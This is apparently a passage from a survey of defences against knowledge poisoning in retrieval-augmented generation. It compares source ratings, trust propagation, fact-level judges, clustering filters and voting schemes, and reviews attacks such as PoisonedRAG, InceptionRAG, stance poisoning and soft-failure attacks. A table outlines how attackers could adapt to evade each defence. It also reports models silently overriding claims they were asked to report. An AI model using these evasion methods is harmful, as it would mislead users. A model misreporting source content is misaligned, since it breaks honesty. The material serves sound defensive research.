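They set the ratings by hand, from 0.95 for peer-reviewed papers to 0.30 for AI-generated text. Government pages get 0.90, blogs 0.50, user-generated content 0.40 and sources of unknown type 0.35. The system first retrieves three times as many documents as it needs, so that it has enough candidates to reorder using the ratings.

The invented example below applies these ratings to the Harwick Bridge:

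| Passage | Source | Similarity | Rating | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Opened in 1913" (false) | AI-generated page | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| "Opened in 1931" (true) | County records office | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| "Opened in 1931" (true) | New local-history site of unknown type | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| List of local bridges, without dates | County council | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.45 |

The rule works as intended on the first two passages, placing the false one well below the true one even though the false one is more similar to the question. But it penalizes the local-history site almost as heavily, although that site is accurate and has the highest similarity. Even a perfect match from an unknown source can't score above 0.35, so any government page with a similarity of at least 0.39 will beat it. If the records office had no page about the bridge, the council's list would come first and the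 model might receive no date.

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tested the rule with ten questions and 120 health documents, ten of which they had written to mislead. The share of relevant documents in the top five rose from 48% to 72%. The ratings contain no information about a document's topic, so this gain probably means the relevant documents in this small collection tended to come from highly rated sources. Another collection might not have that pattern.

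The rule did much less to remove the misleading documents. Their share of the top-five places fell from 32% before reranking to 28% afterwards (from 16 to 14 of 50 places). The number fell for four questions, stayed the same for four and rose for two. This result is weak given that the test favoured the rule, as every misleading document was correctly labelled as AI-generated or user-generated. The rule can only reorder the documents it has, so a badly rated one stays in the top five if fewer than five candidates score higher.

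The size of the penalty also involves a trade-off. On the four questions used for this comparison, the share of relevant documents rose only from 50% to 55% when ratings differed by at most 0.25, but reached 80% with the original, more widely spread ratings. However, larger differences also penalize honest sources with low ratings more heavily.

### Learning ratings from users

Rating sources by hand becomes impractical when a system draws on thousands of sites. *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) instead proposes learning each source's rating from user feedback. A source gains points when its documents contribute to correct answers and loses them when they contribute to errors. The system keeps a separate usefulness score because the developers found that models sometimes answer without using the retrieved documents.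 Storing the ratings on a blockchain can protect them from tampering, but they still depend on users giving accurate feedback.

Feedback covers only a small part of a large corpus. Li and Chen (2026), in *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, use a network of links between documents to extend that feedback to the rest. Documents that share a source or support each other should have similar trust scores. If two documents contradict each other, at most one should have a high score. The system calculates the trust scores that best fit these links and the feedback, then combines them with similarity.

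Take three documents about the Harwick Bridge. A says 1931, B says 1913, and C comes from the same source as B. If the trust scores run from 0 to 1 and all links have equal weight, the system minimises

(τ_A + τ_B − 1)² + (τ_B − τ_C)²

The total is zero, the best possible, whether A is set to 1 and both B and C to 0, or A to 0 and both B and C to 1. The links show that the documents disagree, but not which one is right. If one user confirms A, the system chooses the correct assignment. If that user confirms B instead, the system will distrust A, the true document, and will also trust C, which nobody has checked.

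Li and Chen tested the method on 300 questions from each of three datasets, half of them with false documents written by PoisonedRAG's method. They report better retrieval and more correct answers, even with sparse or noisy feedback. Two of the datasets had no information about sources, so Li and Chen invented source groups, putting true documents in some and false documents in others. Feedback on one false document could therefore lower the scores of others in its group without affecting any true documents. These invented groups don't represent sites like Reddit or Wikipedia, where true and false statements appear on the same site and often on the same page.

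User feedback also depends on people noticing errors. Someone who asks when a bridge opened usually doesn't know the date and may give a thumbs-up to a wrong answer that is clear and confidently worded. Attackers can submit feedback too, and a group's false ratings of one document could do more damage than the same number of random mistaken ratings.

### Asking a language model to rate each fact

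*ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) rates individual facts instead of whole sources. It is designed for questions that need facts from several documents. (The similarly named ReliabilityRAG is a different method, which compares passages after ranking.) A language model splits each document into short facts with a subject, a relation and an object. Another model, the judge, rates each fact from 0 to 10 using its own knowledge. Its instructions give the statement that Einstein was the first winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics as an example of a 0, and the same statement about Röntgen as an example of a 10.

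The system ranks each fact by

R = 0.4 × similarity + 0.6 × credibility

The system then joins highly ranked facts into chains that lead to an answer. Giving similarity more weight let in more misinformation, while giving credibility more weight left out facts the system needed.

Jiang and colleagues tested it on 1,000 questions from each of three datasets, adding one false document per question. In an "ideal" test, every fact from Wikipedia received a high score and every fact from a false document received a low one, whatever it said. The more realistic test used the judge's scores. These are the percentages of exactly correct answers with the language model Llama3-8B:

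| System | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG, no false document | 49.9% | 23.5% | 18.9% |
| Ordinary RAG | 19.3% | 12.5% | 3.3% |
| ReliableRAG, ideal scores | 53.4% | 45.4% | 29.1% |
| ReliableRAG, judge's scores | 40.3% | 29.9% | 19.5% |
| ReliableRAG, rating step removed | 37.8% | 30.1% | 17.2% |
| Dropping documents the judge rates poorly | 38.6% | 23.4% | 15.3% |

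With ideal scores, ReliableRAG did better on poisoned documents than ordinary RAG did on clean ones. With the judge's scores, it lost 10 to 16 points. The judge's ratings added only about two points on HotpotQA and MuSiQue and nothing on 2WikiMultiHopQA, so much of what remained came from splitting documents into facts and linking them.

The judge, a small model called GLM-4-Flash, was good at separating false documents from Wikipedia documents, with an AUC of 0.86. This means that a randomly chosen Wikipedia document had an 86% chance of getting a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one, compared with 50% for guessing. For individual facts, the AUC was only 0.67. That figure may understate the judge's ability, because false documents also contain true facts, and the test counted high ratings for those as mistakes.

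A stronger judge improved accuracy in a simplified version of the system. The share of correct answers on HotpotQA was 29.5% without ratings, 34.4% with ratings from GLM-4-Flash and 41.3% with ratings from the larger Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The seven-point gain from changing only the judge seems substantial, though Jiang and colleagues call the differences between judges relatively small. Current leading models would probably do better still on these questions, which draw on facts from Wikipedia, but they would face the same limitation as the TREC systems on facts missing from their training data.

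A model also has to extract and rate the facts from every document, which an operator can do in advance for a closed corpus but not for pages fetched from a live search. Building the chains then takes more model calls for each question, but the final prompt is shorter, at about 156 tokens on HotpotQA instead of 580.

### How an attacker could adapt

The published tests used ordinary web pages or planted text that wasn't redesigned to defeat the ranking methods, so they don't show how well the methods would resist an adaptive attack.

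| Method | False text in the test | Possible adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| TREC systems | Real web pages | Agree with the right answer at first, then add a false detail |
| Upadhyay and Viviani | Real web pages | Copy accurate medical text and change one claim |
| Deng and colleagues; Sriram and colleagues | No planted text | State false evidence plainly, so that it looks useful |
| Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon | Planted documents with honest labels | Obtain a label with a high rating |
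| Li and Chen | Texts written by PoisonedRAG's method | Submit false feedback |
| Jiang and colleagues | Documents written by a language model | Reword a claim until a similar judge rates it highly |

The last adaptation resembles CRCP's use of stand-in models. Jiang and colleagues' test doesn't show whether it would work, because GLM-4-Flash wrote the false documents without seeing how the judge would rate them, even though the judge was the same model.

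Source ratings have a different weakness. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon acknowledge that an attacker could avoid their penalty by giving false text a trusted label. They describe documents with such labels as harder to suppress in a figure caption, but leave a fuller test to future work.

The attacker may not need to fake a label. In the bridge example, a false passage on an AI-generated page can score at most 0.30, below the records office's 0.72. On a government site, the passage would need a similarity of just over 0.80 to outrank the records office. Source ratings therefore give attackers more reason to plant text on trusted sites, and the Dark Sourcery scammers had already posted their numbers on university and government websites. A rating for the whole site gives a false edit the same advantage as the accurate pages around it.

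## What can be caught between ranking and the final answer?

After ranking, the system holds perhaps five to fifty passages instead of millions. That is few enough for slow checks, such as comparing every passage with every other or having a language model read each one separately. Some defences delete suspicious passages, while others keep all the passages but limit how much any one can change the answer.

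The defences can't look up the true answer, so they look for traces that attacks tend to leave, such as wording copied from the question, or one claim repeated across several passages. An honest mistake usually leaves no trace of this kind, so most of these filters would let it through.

### Text written to fit one question

Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues, in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built a filter called FilterRAG that looks for passages tailored to a single question. A small language model first answers the question from each passage alone. The filter then finds the words in the passage that resemble words in the question or in that answer, and calculates

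density = (occurrences of matching words) / (number of different words in the passage)

FilterRAG deletes any passage with a density of 0.2 or more. The true sentence "The Harwick Bridge opened in 1931" has six different words, and at least four of them (Harwick, Bridge, opened and 1931) match the question or its answer. Its density is therefore at least 0.67, and FilterRAG would delete it. A long article that mentions the date once would pass. The filter detects how directly a passage answers the question. This is useful for spotting PoisonedRAG's texts, but it would also penalize a well-written FAQ page.

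Edemacu and colleagues tested FilterRAG only against PoisonedRAG. On Natural Questions (NQ) with GPT-4o, it cut the attack's success rate from 86% to 3%. Accuracy was 77%, compared with 83% with an unpoisoned corpus. They attribute the gap mainly to the filter deleting genuine passages, though they didn't count how many were lost. The loss was larger on HotpotQA when the attacker had tuned the planted texts to the retriever, with accuracy at 73% instead of 91%, even though none of those texts got past the filter.

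*TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-layer filter that includes a simpler test of the same kind. PoisonedRAG's black-box texts begin with the question, so one layer compares the question with the first 20 tokens of each passage and deletes close matches. This layer alone cut the attack's success on NQ from 67% to 4%, but it is easy to evade. When the attacker reworded the question in the planted texts, almost all of them still reached the top 50, and the layer deleted only one passage per hundred questions.

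### Passages that agree too closely

Attackers often plant several texts that support the same false answer, and these tend to resemble one another. Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, found that planted texts were closer to each other than to genuine passages in 896 of 900 cases. Their filter retrieves ten passages instead of five, drops near-duplicates and groups the rest by similarity. It then gives each group of at least three passages a suspicion score:

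suspicion = (similarity to the question) × log(group size + 1) / (average distance from the group's centre)

The filter deletes the group with the highest score. In tests with five planted texts per question, three kinds of attack and six language models, the attacks' average success rate on each dataset was 16% or lower. The filter deleted 0–10% of the genuine passages in these tests and 11.4% when nothing was poisoned.

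The loss was much larger when the genuine passages agreed with one another in similar words. When Jiao and colleagues added paraphrases of correct passages to an unpoisoned collection, GuardRAG deleted 35.6% of the passages, and accuracy fell from 90% to 72%.

An attacker who knows about the filter can also spread the planted texts out. Jiao and colleagues simulated an attacker who wrote 15 candidates and used feedback from the filter to choose the five that clustered least. GuardRAG still lowered this attack's success rate from 77% to 23%, but it held an ordinary attack on the same system to 6%. The filter ignores groups smaller than three, so it can't stop attacks that plant a single passage, such as CorruptRAG.

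Detectors that look for an outlier have the opposite weakness. They can miss an attack when all the retrieved passages are planted, because no single score stands out. Dahal and Xiong tested two detectors that block the answer when the spread of retrieval scores looks abnormal. On HotpotQA, each blocked 59 of the 60 successful attacks that used one planted text, but neither blocked any of the 96 that used five.

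TRIS also groups passages by similarity, but it keeps the largest group and deletes the others. GuardRAG treats close agreement as a sign of coordination, whereas TRIS treats the majority as probably genuine. If three similarly worded pages about the Harwick Bridge are genuine and a fourth is planted, GuardRAG may delete the three genuine ones, while a majority rule would probably keep them. If the three are planted and the fourth is genuine, GuardRAG may delete the planted ones, while a majority rule would probably keep them. An operator can't know which rule to use without knowing how many of the passages are planted.

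The majority rule in TRIS also distinguishes poorly between planted and genuine text. In a test on NQ with reworded questions, the first two layers deleted about 17 of 50 passages, nearly all through this rule. Almost five of the 50 were planted, and about half of those were kept. The layers must therefore have deleted around 14.6 of the 45 genuine passages, or 32%. Many passages near the bottom of a list of 50 are probably of little use, so these deletions may harm the answer less than one would expect from the percentage alone.

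### Conflict with what the model already knows

The last layer of TRIS has a language model answer the question from memory, then judge whether each passage contradicts that answer. The layer deletes a passage only when the contradiction is clear and the passage gives no sign of a legitimate update. Against the reworded texts on NQ, this lowered the attack's success from 32% to 15% and raised accuracy from 43% to 61%, but it added 16–19 seconds per question.

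This layer depends on the model having learned the answer in training. It deleted nothing on ten questions about events after the model's training ended, although the other two layers still removed the planted texts. On HotpotQA, most of the attacks that still succeeded used passages that copied Wikipedia's style and named a plausible but wrong person or place.

TrustRAG, which Zhou and colleagues published in 2025, also draws on the model's memory. Dahal and Xiong describe it as filtering out suspicious passages, then having the model resolve conflicts between the remaining passages and its own knowledge. Bin Munir and colleagues describe a reranker with a learned trust score and an optional consistency check, so the two teams may not have tested exactly the same system.

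These are the results on NQ against PoisonedRAG's black-box attack:

| Filter | Tested by | Planted texts | Success before and after | Genuine passages lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FilterRAG | Edemacu and colleagues | 2 among 4 passages | 86% → 3% | Not counted |
| GuardRAG | Jiao and colleagues | 5 among 10 | 40% → 0% | 6% |
| TRIS, first two layers | Bin Munir and colleagues | 5 among 50 | 67% → 3% | About 32% in the test with reworded texts |
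| TrustRAG | Bin Munir and colleagues | 5 among 50 | 67% → 2% | Not counted |
| TrustRAG | Dahal and Xiong | 1 per question | 42% → 7% (endorsed) | Not counted |

Attack success rates before filtering range from 40% to 86% for what is nominally the same attack, so the rates after filtering don't show which filter is best. They do show that all four filters work well against the attack they were built to stop, but that is a limited test. Rewording the questions raised the success rate against TRIS from 3% to 32%, and Nie and colleagues' CRCP attack still succeeded 69% of the time against TrustRAG.

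### One vote for each passage

RobustRAG, the system presented in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), limits the effect of planted passages without trying to identify them. The language model answers the question once for each passage, without seeing the others, so a planted passage can corrupt only the answer based on it. The system then combines the answers, using a majority vote for multiple-choice questions.

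Suppose the leading answer has v₁ votes and the runner-up has v₂, and an attacker gains control of m passages. The worst case is that all m had supported the leader and now support the runner-up. The leader then has v₁ − m votes and the runner-up has v₂ + m, so the leader survives if

v₁ − m > v₂ + m, or v₁ − v₂ > 2m

Suppose nine passages vote 8 to 1 for an answer, a margin of 7. Each vote the attacker switches to the other answer reduces the margin by 2. If the attacker controls three of the eight passages, the original answer still wins 5 to 4, but with a fourth, the attacker's answer wins 5 to 4.

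Xiang and colleagues instead count only the votes from passages the attacker doesn't control, and require the leader's margin among those to exceed m. In the example, removing three of the leader's votes leaves 5 to 1, a margin of 4, which exceeds 3. The two versions agree in the worst case, because v₁ − m − v₂ > m is the same inequality as v₁ − v₂ > 2m. The 2m version can be stricter than necessary when the attacker adds passages instead of editing existing ones, because new passages push the lowest-ranked ones off the list, and those may not have supported the leader.

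Free-text answers are harder to count, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG therefore counts keywords. Each passage's answer can add only one to a keyword's count, and the model writes the final answer from the frequent keywords without seeing the passages again.

Another version chooses the answer one token at a time by adding up the probabilities that the model gives each token after reading each passage. One of the paper's theorems covers this version. If A and B are the totals for the two leading tokens from the uncontrolled passages, the leading token is safe when

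A − B > η + m

If the gap between the totals is no larger than η, the system uses the token the model would choose without any passages. With η set to 0, this is the same voting condition with fractional votes.

The theorem for the keyword version has no single margin, so the testing procedure works out which sets of keywords an attacker could produce, generates an answer from each set and records the worst answer.

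Xiang and colleagues use these results to calculate certified accuracy, the share of questions that the system answers correctly whatever the attacker writes in the passages they control. With one planted passage among ten, certified accuracy was 69–71% on multiple-choice questions about the news. On NQ, where answers are free text, it was 26–36%, compared with 53–62% accuracy without an attack. Real attacks did less damage than the worst case. With Mistral-7B on NQ, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 37% to 7–12%. Answering from each passage separately made the system 1.2 to 3.7 times slower.

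The certification procedure requires clean passages and the correct answer, so it can be used to test a system but not to certify a live answer. With a simple vote, however, an operator can check a live answer by its margin. If an attacker changes m votes, the margin shifts by at most 2m, so an answer that wins by more than 2m would also have won without the attack. The operator could have the system decline to answer otherwise, but would have to guess m.

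### Using rank to break ties

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) replaces the vote with a test of consistency. The language model also answers from each passage separately, but a second model then checks every pair of answers for a contradiction. The system looks for the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict one another. If two sets are equally large, it chooses the one with higher-ranked passages, so it would choose passages 1, 2 and 3 over passages 1, 2 and 5. The language model then reads the chosen passages together and writes the answer, which preserves more detail than a list of keywords. Without an attack, GPT-4o-mini's short biographies scored 80 out of 100 with ReliabilityRAG and 61 with RobustRAG.

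Shen and colleagues treat rank as a sign of reliability because decades of work against search engine manipulation have made high positions hard for an attacker to reach. In their main tests, the attacker planted an instruction rather than a false statement in one of ten passages. With the defence, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on NQ was 66% without an attack, 65% with the planted passage in last place and 60% with it in first place. Without the defence, the same two attacks reduced accuracy to 41% and 31%, respectively. They report similar trends for false statements.

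That reasoning applies to web search but not to a closed corpus with a dense retriever, where text written to match the question can easily reach the top. Bin Munir and colleagues found a planted text in first place for every NQ question they attacked. Breaking ties by rank would then favour the attacker. Xiang and colleagues did not use rank because attackers can manipulate it.

If the contradiction checker makes no mistakes and the attacker controls fewer than half of the passages, ReliabilityRAG selects exactly the genuine ones. The voting condition gives the same limit, because when all k passages support one answer, the margin is k, which exceeds 2m only if m is less than k/2.

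The paper's main theorem allows for an imperfect checker but assumes that the attacker controls at most a fifth of the passages. The checker's rate of false contradictions between genuine answers must be below μ/g, where g is the number of genuine passages and μ is a constant smaller than ½. The theorem also limits how often the checker may miss a real contradiction. With eight genuine passages out of ten, it allows roughly a 6% rate of false contradictions and a 14% rate of missed ones. Even then, it guarantees a high chance of success only when k is "large enough", and the permitted rate of false contradictions shrinks as k grows, to about 1% with 40 genuine passages out of 50.

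The checker that Shen and colleagues used is about 91% accurate on a standard test and 70% accurate on a deliberately difficult one. Comparing short answers is a different task, so the error rates don't transfer directly, but they give little reason to think the system meets the theorem's conditions. The experiments are better evidence for ReliabilityRAG than the theorem is.

### Where the guarantees stop

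Neither guarantee holds once the attacker controls half the passages. Jiao and colleagues compared these two defences with their own method, GuardRAG, using ten passages. Against ReliabilityRAG with GPT-4o, PoisonedRAG succeeded 14–20% of the time with three planted texts and 37–46% with five. The results with five were worse than having no defence on two of the three datasets. Against RobustRAG with Llama-2-13B, the success rate rose from 20–33% to 62–76%. Jiao and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but the mathematics also predicts failure at five out of ten.

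The margin is often small before any attack, because passages that don't contain the answer don't vote. The CorruptRAG paper found that often fewer than three of the top five passages are relevant. If two passages vote for the correct answer and the others abstain, the margin is 2, which doesn't exceed 2m even when m is 1. An attacker who takes over one of those two passages can force a tie.

Voting also works badly when an answer depends on several passages. Suppose someone asks where the designer of the Harwick Bridge was born. One passage names the designer and another gives the designer's birthplace. The model can't answer from either passage alone, so it responds "I don't know" to both, and a planted passage that names a town provides the only vote. RobustRAG can give the model groups of passages instead of single ones, but that leaves fewer votes, and one planted passage then corrupts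 a whole group. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that a single passage can answer, and suggest splitting harder questions into simpler ones.

The size of this problem is uncertain. Bin Munir and colleagues tested RobustRAG under attack on HotpotQA, which has many such questions. Its accuracy was 5% in one run and 53% in a smaller one, and they couldn't explain the difference. Adjusting one setting raised accuracy to 67%. They also used a simplified version of RobustRAG's keyword extraction.

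An answer can be guaranteed against attackers and still be false, because the guarantee is based on the number of passages, even when several come from the same source. Suppose eight websites copied the wrong opening date from the same old newspaper and one has the right date. The vote is 8 to 1 for the error, and under the condition, three planted passages can't overturn it. Attackers can also exploit the fact that copies are counted separately, as the scammers in Dark Sourcery did with their phone numbers.

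### What the attack success rate leaves out

Since refusals and other wrong answers count as failed attacks, an operator should read the attack success rate alongside accuracy. Most published results include both, so a reader can estimate how many answers were neither the attacker's nor correct. With FilterRAG's threshold at 0.1, GPT-4 gave the planted answer on 5% of MS MARCO questions and the correct one on 62.4%, so at least 32.6% of its answers contained neither. With the threshold at 0.2, the attack success rate was 9%, but accuracy was 84%, leaving as few as 7% with neither. An operator who looked only at attack success would choose 0.1, which is the worse setting because its accuracy is much lower.

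In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong propose recording four answers to each question, with and without poisoning and with and without the defence, to show how many planted answers a defence prevents and how many it introduces. With one planted text on HotpotQA, text matching showed no net change under their adapted TrustRAG, counting 20 planted answers as prevented and 20 as introduced. When they read all 40 pairs of answers, they found that 16 of the preventions were real but only 6 of the introductions were. In the other 14 introductions, the defended answer mentioned the false claim while questioning or rejecting it.

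A single success rate would not show the six real introductions. Some defences do more harm than good. When Dahal and Xiong instructed Llama-3-8B to be cautious about unreliable evidence, the share of answers endorsing the planted claim rose from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 42% to 55% on NQ.

Blocking the planted answer may also leave the user without a useful one. Dahal and Xiong ran TrustRAG on 200 unpoisoned questions from each dataset and had a language model judge the answers. On HotpotQA, the judge confirmed 87 answers as correct without TrustRAG but only 29 with it, and couldn't decide about another 147. On NQ, the number confirmed fell from 92 to 45, with 139 undecided under TrustRAG. The judge was unreliable, agreeing with people on only 50 of 98 answers when undecided verdicts count as disagreements. Dahal and Xiong therefore leave open whether TrustRAG harms ordinary answers,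 but many of its replies were evidently too vague for the judge to mark as right or wrong.

Their versions of TrustRAG and RobustRAG are adaptations, so the exact figures may not apply to the originals. The objection to relying on attack success alone doesn't depend on those figures.

### Tracing a false answer to its source

When a false answer gets through, an operator needs to find the passage behind it, or the same text will mislead the next person who asks. Cui and Liu propose logging the exact passages behind each answer. After someone reports an error, their method hides one piece of text at a time and reruns the question to see whether the answer changes. This can identify a single false sentence, so the operator can remove it without deleting the accurate text around it. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues,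 2026) introduces TRACE, which checks for a planted claim before the model answers. It calculates which words in each passage most affect the model's output and raises an alarm if the same influential words recur across passages. In a balanced setting, it detected 88% of PoisonedRAG attacks and raised false alarms on 13% of clean questions. The false-alarm rate rose to 39% in a small test where at least three genuine passages supported the correct answer, because TRACE can't distinguish genuine passages that agree from planted passages that repeat a false claim.

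## Would a factually reliable retriever be enough?

Even if a retriever never ranked a false passage above a true one that contains the answer, false text could still reach the language model. For the Harwick Bridge, such a retriever would rank every passage giving 1931 above any passage giving 1913. But if the corpus holds only two true passages about the opening and k is 5, false passages can fill the other three places. In a data void, where no true passage exists, a false one could even come first.

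Murshed (2026) measured how much lower-ranked results matter in *StaleBench*, using facts that had changed, such as which team a cyclist rides for. On 468 test questions, ordinary vector search ranked an outdated statement first 53.0% of the time. Reordering the top two results by date put the current statement first for 92.5% of questions, but the top five still contained both versions for 97.4%. Murshed then compared a system that had overwritten the old versions with one that had kept them. For every question, both systems ranked the same statement first. When the statements carried no dates, the system that had overwritten the old versions gave more accurate answers, by 29.5 points with one language model and 65.6 points with another.

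A retriever would have to remove false passages, not just rank them lower. Even then, the model could give a misleading or outdated answer.

### True passages that all argue for one side

In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested whether accurate documents could tilt a system's answers to 210 questions that have no agreed answer, spread over 42 topics. They call this attack stance poisoning. For each topic, they added two to seven documents that all argued for the same side. Two people checked 252 of the 588 documents and concluded that all 252 made verifiable claims that their sources supported.

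A separate language model labelled each answer as in favour, neutral or against, which gives a stance score for the whole set:

s = (answers in favour − answers against) / (all answers counted)

Without the added documents, the score was +0.043, which is close to even. Adding two documents in favour per topic raised it to +0.115, and adding seven raised it to +0.373. With seven, answers in favour outnumbered answers against by 37 per hundred questions, although the planted documents made up only about 19% of the documents arguing either side of a topic.

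The proposed defence leaves the retriever alone and changes which of its results the language model receives. A small classifier labels the top 20 passages by the side they take. The system then picks two in favour, two against and one neutral, searching further down the list if it runs short. It also adds an instruction warning the model that its material may be unbalanced. These are the scores with seven planted documents per topic:

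| Defence | Planted documents in favour | Planted documents against |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.373 | −0.325 |
| Instruction only | +0.256 | −0.291 |
| Balanced selection only | +0.153 | +0.038 |
| Both | +0.024 | +0.019 |

The selection step accounts for most of the reduction in bias, even though it doesn't identify the planted documents. The model still received about one of them per question, compared with 1.4 to 1.7 before. Another method, which avoids repetitive passages, let through slightly fewer planted documents but left more bias when they argued against (−0.148). The five passages it selected could differ in wording and still take the same side.

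A score near zero doesn't mean that each answer is balanced, since 105 answers in favour and 105 against would also average zero. The quality ratings are better evidence of balance. With no attack, the defence raised the rating for covering the arguments from 4.0 to 4.5 out of 5, and human reviewers of a smaller sample also preferred its answers.

The fixed quota would do harm on a settled question. If asked whether to put ice on a burn, the system would look for two passages in favour. Someone has to decide which questions are contested before applying the quota, and removing false passages first would help. Even without an attacker, a corpus that happens to hold more documents from one side could tilt answers in the same way.

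### True statements that suggest a false conclusion

Accurate passages can also mislead about facts. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, studied 1,090 rumours from six news events. They had language models arrange truthful fragments into social media posts that hinted at a rumour without stating it as fact. Fourteen other models read the posts, summarised them and then judged whether they supported the rumour. Twelve of the 14 accepted the rumour more than 65% of the time.

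One rumour was that the police officer Ahmed Merabet was the first victim of the Charlie Hebdo attack. The posts placed Merabet at the scene when the attack began and later reported his death. Neither fact establishes the order of the deaths, but the model inferred that he was the first victim. A retriever that checked each post for accuracy would have found no false statement to remove.

Asking the model several times didn't solve the problem. Acceptance stayed above 50% when the researchers took a majority vote among five runs, and also when another model reviewed the runs alongside the original posts. All the runs used the same posts, so their agreement added no new evidence.

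These figures measure how often a model accepted a claim the posts hadn't established, not how often the claim was false. Some of the inferences seem reasonable. In another example, the posts mention a lost radar signal and a timestamp of 9:39, and the rumour is that the plane vanished from radar at 9:39. The researchers also supplied the posts directly in a simulated feed, so the results don't show how often a search would retrieve such posts together.

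### False passages that never give the wrong answer

*InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related attack that splits a falsehood across two passages. In the paper's example, the attacker wants the system to say that Argentina won the 2018 World Cup. One passage says that Argentina won the 2016 Olympic Games, and the other says that the winner of those Games also won the 2018 World Cup. The model combines the two passages and infers the attacker's answer.

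Both passages are false, so a retriever that checked every claim would remove them. But neither passage answers the question alone, so a retriever trained only to tell right answers from wrong ones would have no answers to compare. With Gemini 2.0 Flash and two planted passages among ten, the attack succeeded on 88.0% of NQ, 90.3% of HotpotQA and 83.3% of MS MARCO questions. PoisonedRAG succeeded on 32.3%, 76.2% and 51.3% under the same limits. On NQ, the new attack still succeeded 40.6% of the time against FilterRAG and 56.5% against ReliabilityRAG.

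The two-step reasoning explains only part of the attack's success. The attackers also added wording that made the planted passages seem authoritative, and refined it by testing it on the system. Without that wording, the success rate fell to 40–66%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that larger models are more vulnerable because they reason better, citing success rates on NQ of 88.0% for Gemini and 46.0% for Llama-2-7B. That is plausible, but those two models differ in much more than size. Voting passage by passage made the attack less successful, but it also reduced accuracy on genuine questions that need several passages.

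An attacker may also want to keep the system from giving a definite answer. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) defines a soft failure as a fluent, on-topic reply that gives the user nothing definite. When asked where the film *The Great Outdoors* takes place, the system named Bass Lake, California, before the attack. Afterward, it mentioned Bass Lake and two other lakes, said that the records conflicted, and recommended consulting several sources. The conflict was made up, as was the archival body that the planted passage cited for it.

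The researchers added one such passage to the usual five, so it didn't push out any genuine evidence. A language model rated each reply's usefulness from 1 to 5, and ratings from 2 to 3.5 counted as soft failures. Across three datasets and three older open models, 80–98% of replies were soft failures. Planted texts written to target Llama-2-7B also worked on 67% of questions with GPT-4.1 mini, 71% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 47% with Claude 3.5 Haiku.

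Checking the model's citations lowered the rate on NQ only from 91% to 86%, and making the model verify its evidence lowered it to 62%. The usual attack success rate would not measure any of this damage. A perfect filter would reject the invented archive, but it would pass an accurate page about a real, minor disagreement between sources, and that page might make a cautious model just as vague.

### Facts that have changed

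A document that was accurate when it was written can give the wrong answer to a question about the present. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and platform policy. One is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overrule *Chevron*, a precedent that for four decades had required courts to defer to federal agencies. An accurate 2015 article explaining *Chevron* would mislead someone asking about current law.

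In the study, one outdated document caused a Llama model to give wrong answers to 30% of the questions it had answered correctly without retrieval, and a Qwen model to 37%. Telling the models to follow the document raised these figures to 66% and 75%. In a separate stress test on medical questions, GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83 correct answers.

Ahmed and colleagues gave the models the same old document with two question dates, one from when the guidance still applied and one from after its withdrawal, and most answers barely changed. When the prompt also stated when the guidance had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the correct answer in all 50 cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 47.

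That information has to come from something other than similarity scores. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy amended from 30 days to 60, where both versions are almost equally similar to the question. It cites VersionRAG, which tracks document versions and answered 90% of questions correctly, compared with 58% for ordinary RAG.

Favouring recent documents is a cruder fix. In Ahmed and colleagues' tests, a reranker that used dates reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10.0 points when the dates were right, but wrong dates could make it favour outdated text. Old guidance may also still be in force. An operator cannot simply delete every superseded version either, because a customer who bought something under the 30-day policy may need to know what it said.

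### When someone asks about the falsehood

Fact-checks have to repeat the claims they refute. The system in *A Generative-AI-Driven Claim Retrieval System Capable of Detecting and Retrieving Claims* (2025) stores each fact-check with the claim it addresses, and one entry begins "Fact-checked claim: Vaccines cause autism". Someone who asks whether vaccines cause autism needs that entry. A retriever that removed every passage containing a false statement would remove it, along with histories of the anti-vaccine movement.

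The retriever would have to distinguish passages that assert a claim from passages that report it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) found that language models of the time often failed to make this distinction, and so flagged replies to misinformation as misinformation. Prompts that explained the distinction reduced the errors. Newer models may do better, but a retriever has less information to work with because it represents each passage as a single vector.

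Sometimes the user needs the original falsehood rather than a correction. A journalist studying the Pravda network wants to know what its pages claim, and a company investigating a scam wants the text with the fake phone number. An operator could keep such passages and label them as false, but the language model must then convey their content accurately. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes a tendency for models to silently override a document's claims when the task is to report them, and attributes it to alignment training.

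### The case for checking in the retriever

*RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) argues for stopping poisoning at the retrieval stage, without changing the language model. If the chance r that a false passage reaches the model is zero, it doesn't matter how easily that passage would have misled the model. An operator can also replace the model without rebuilding the defence. Yang and colleagues' balancing step, applied just after retrieval, supports this second argument. It worked unchanged with four other generators, bringing every stance score within 0.063 of zero.

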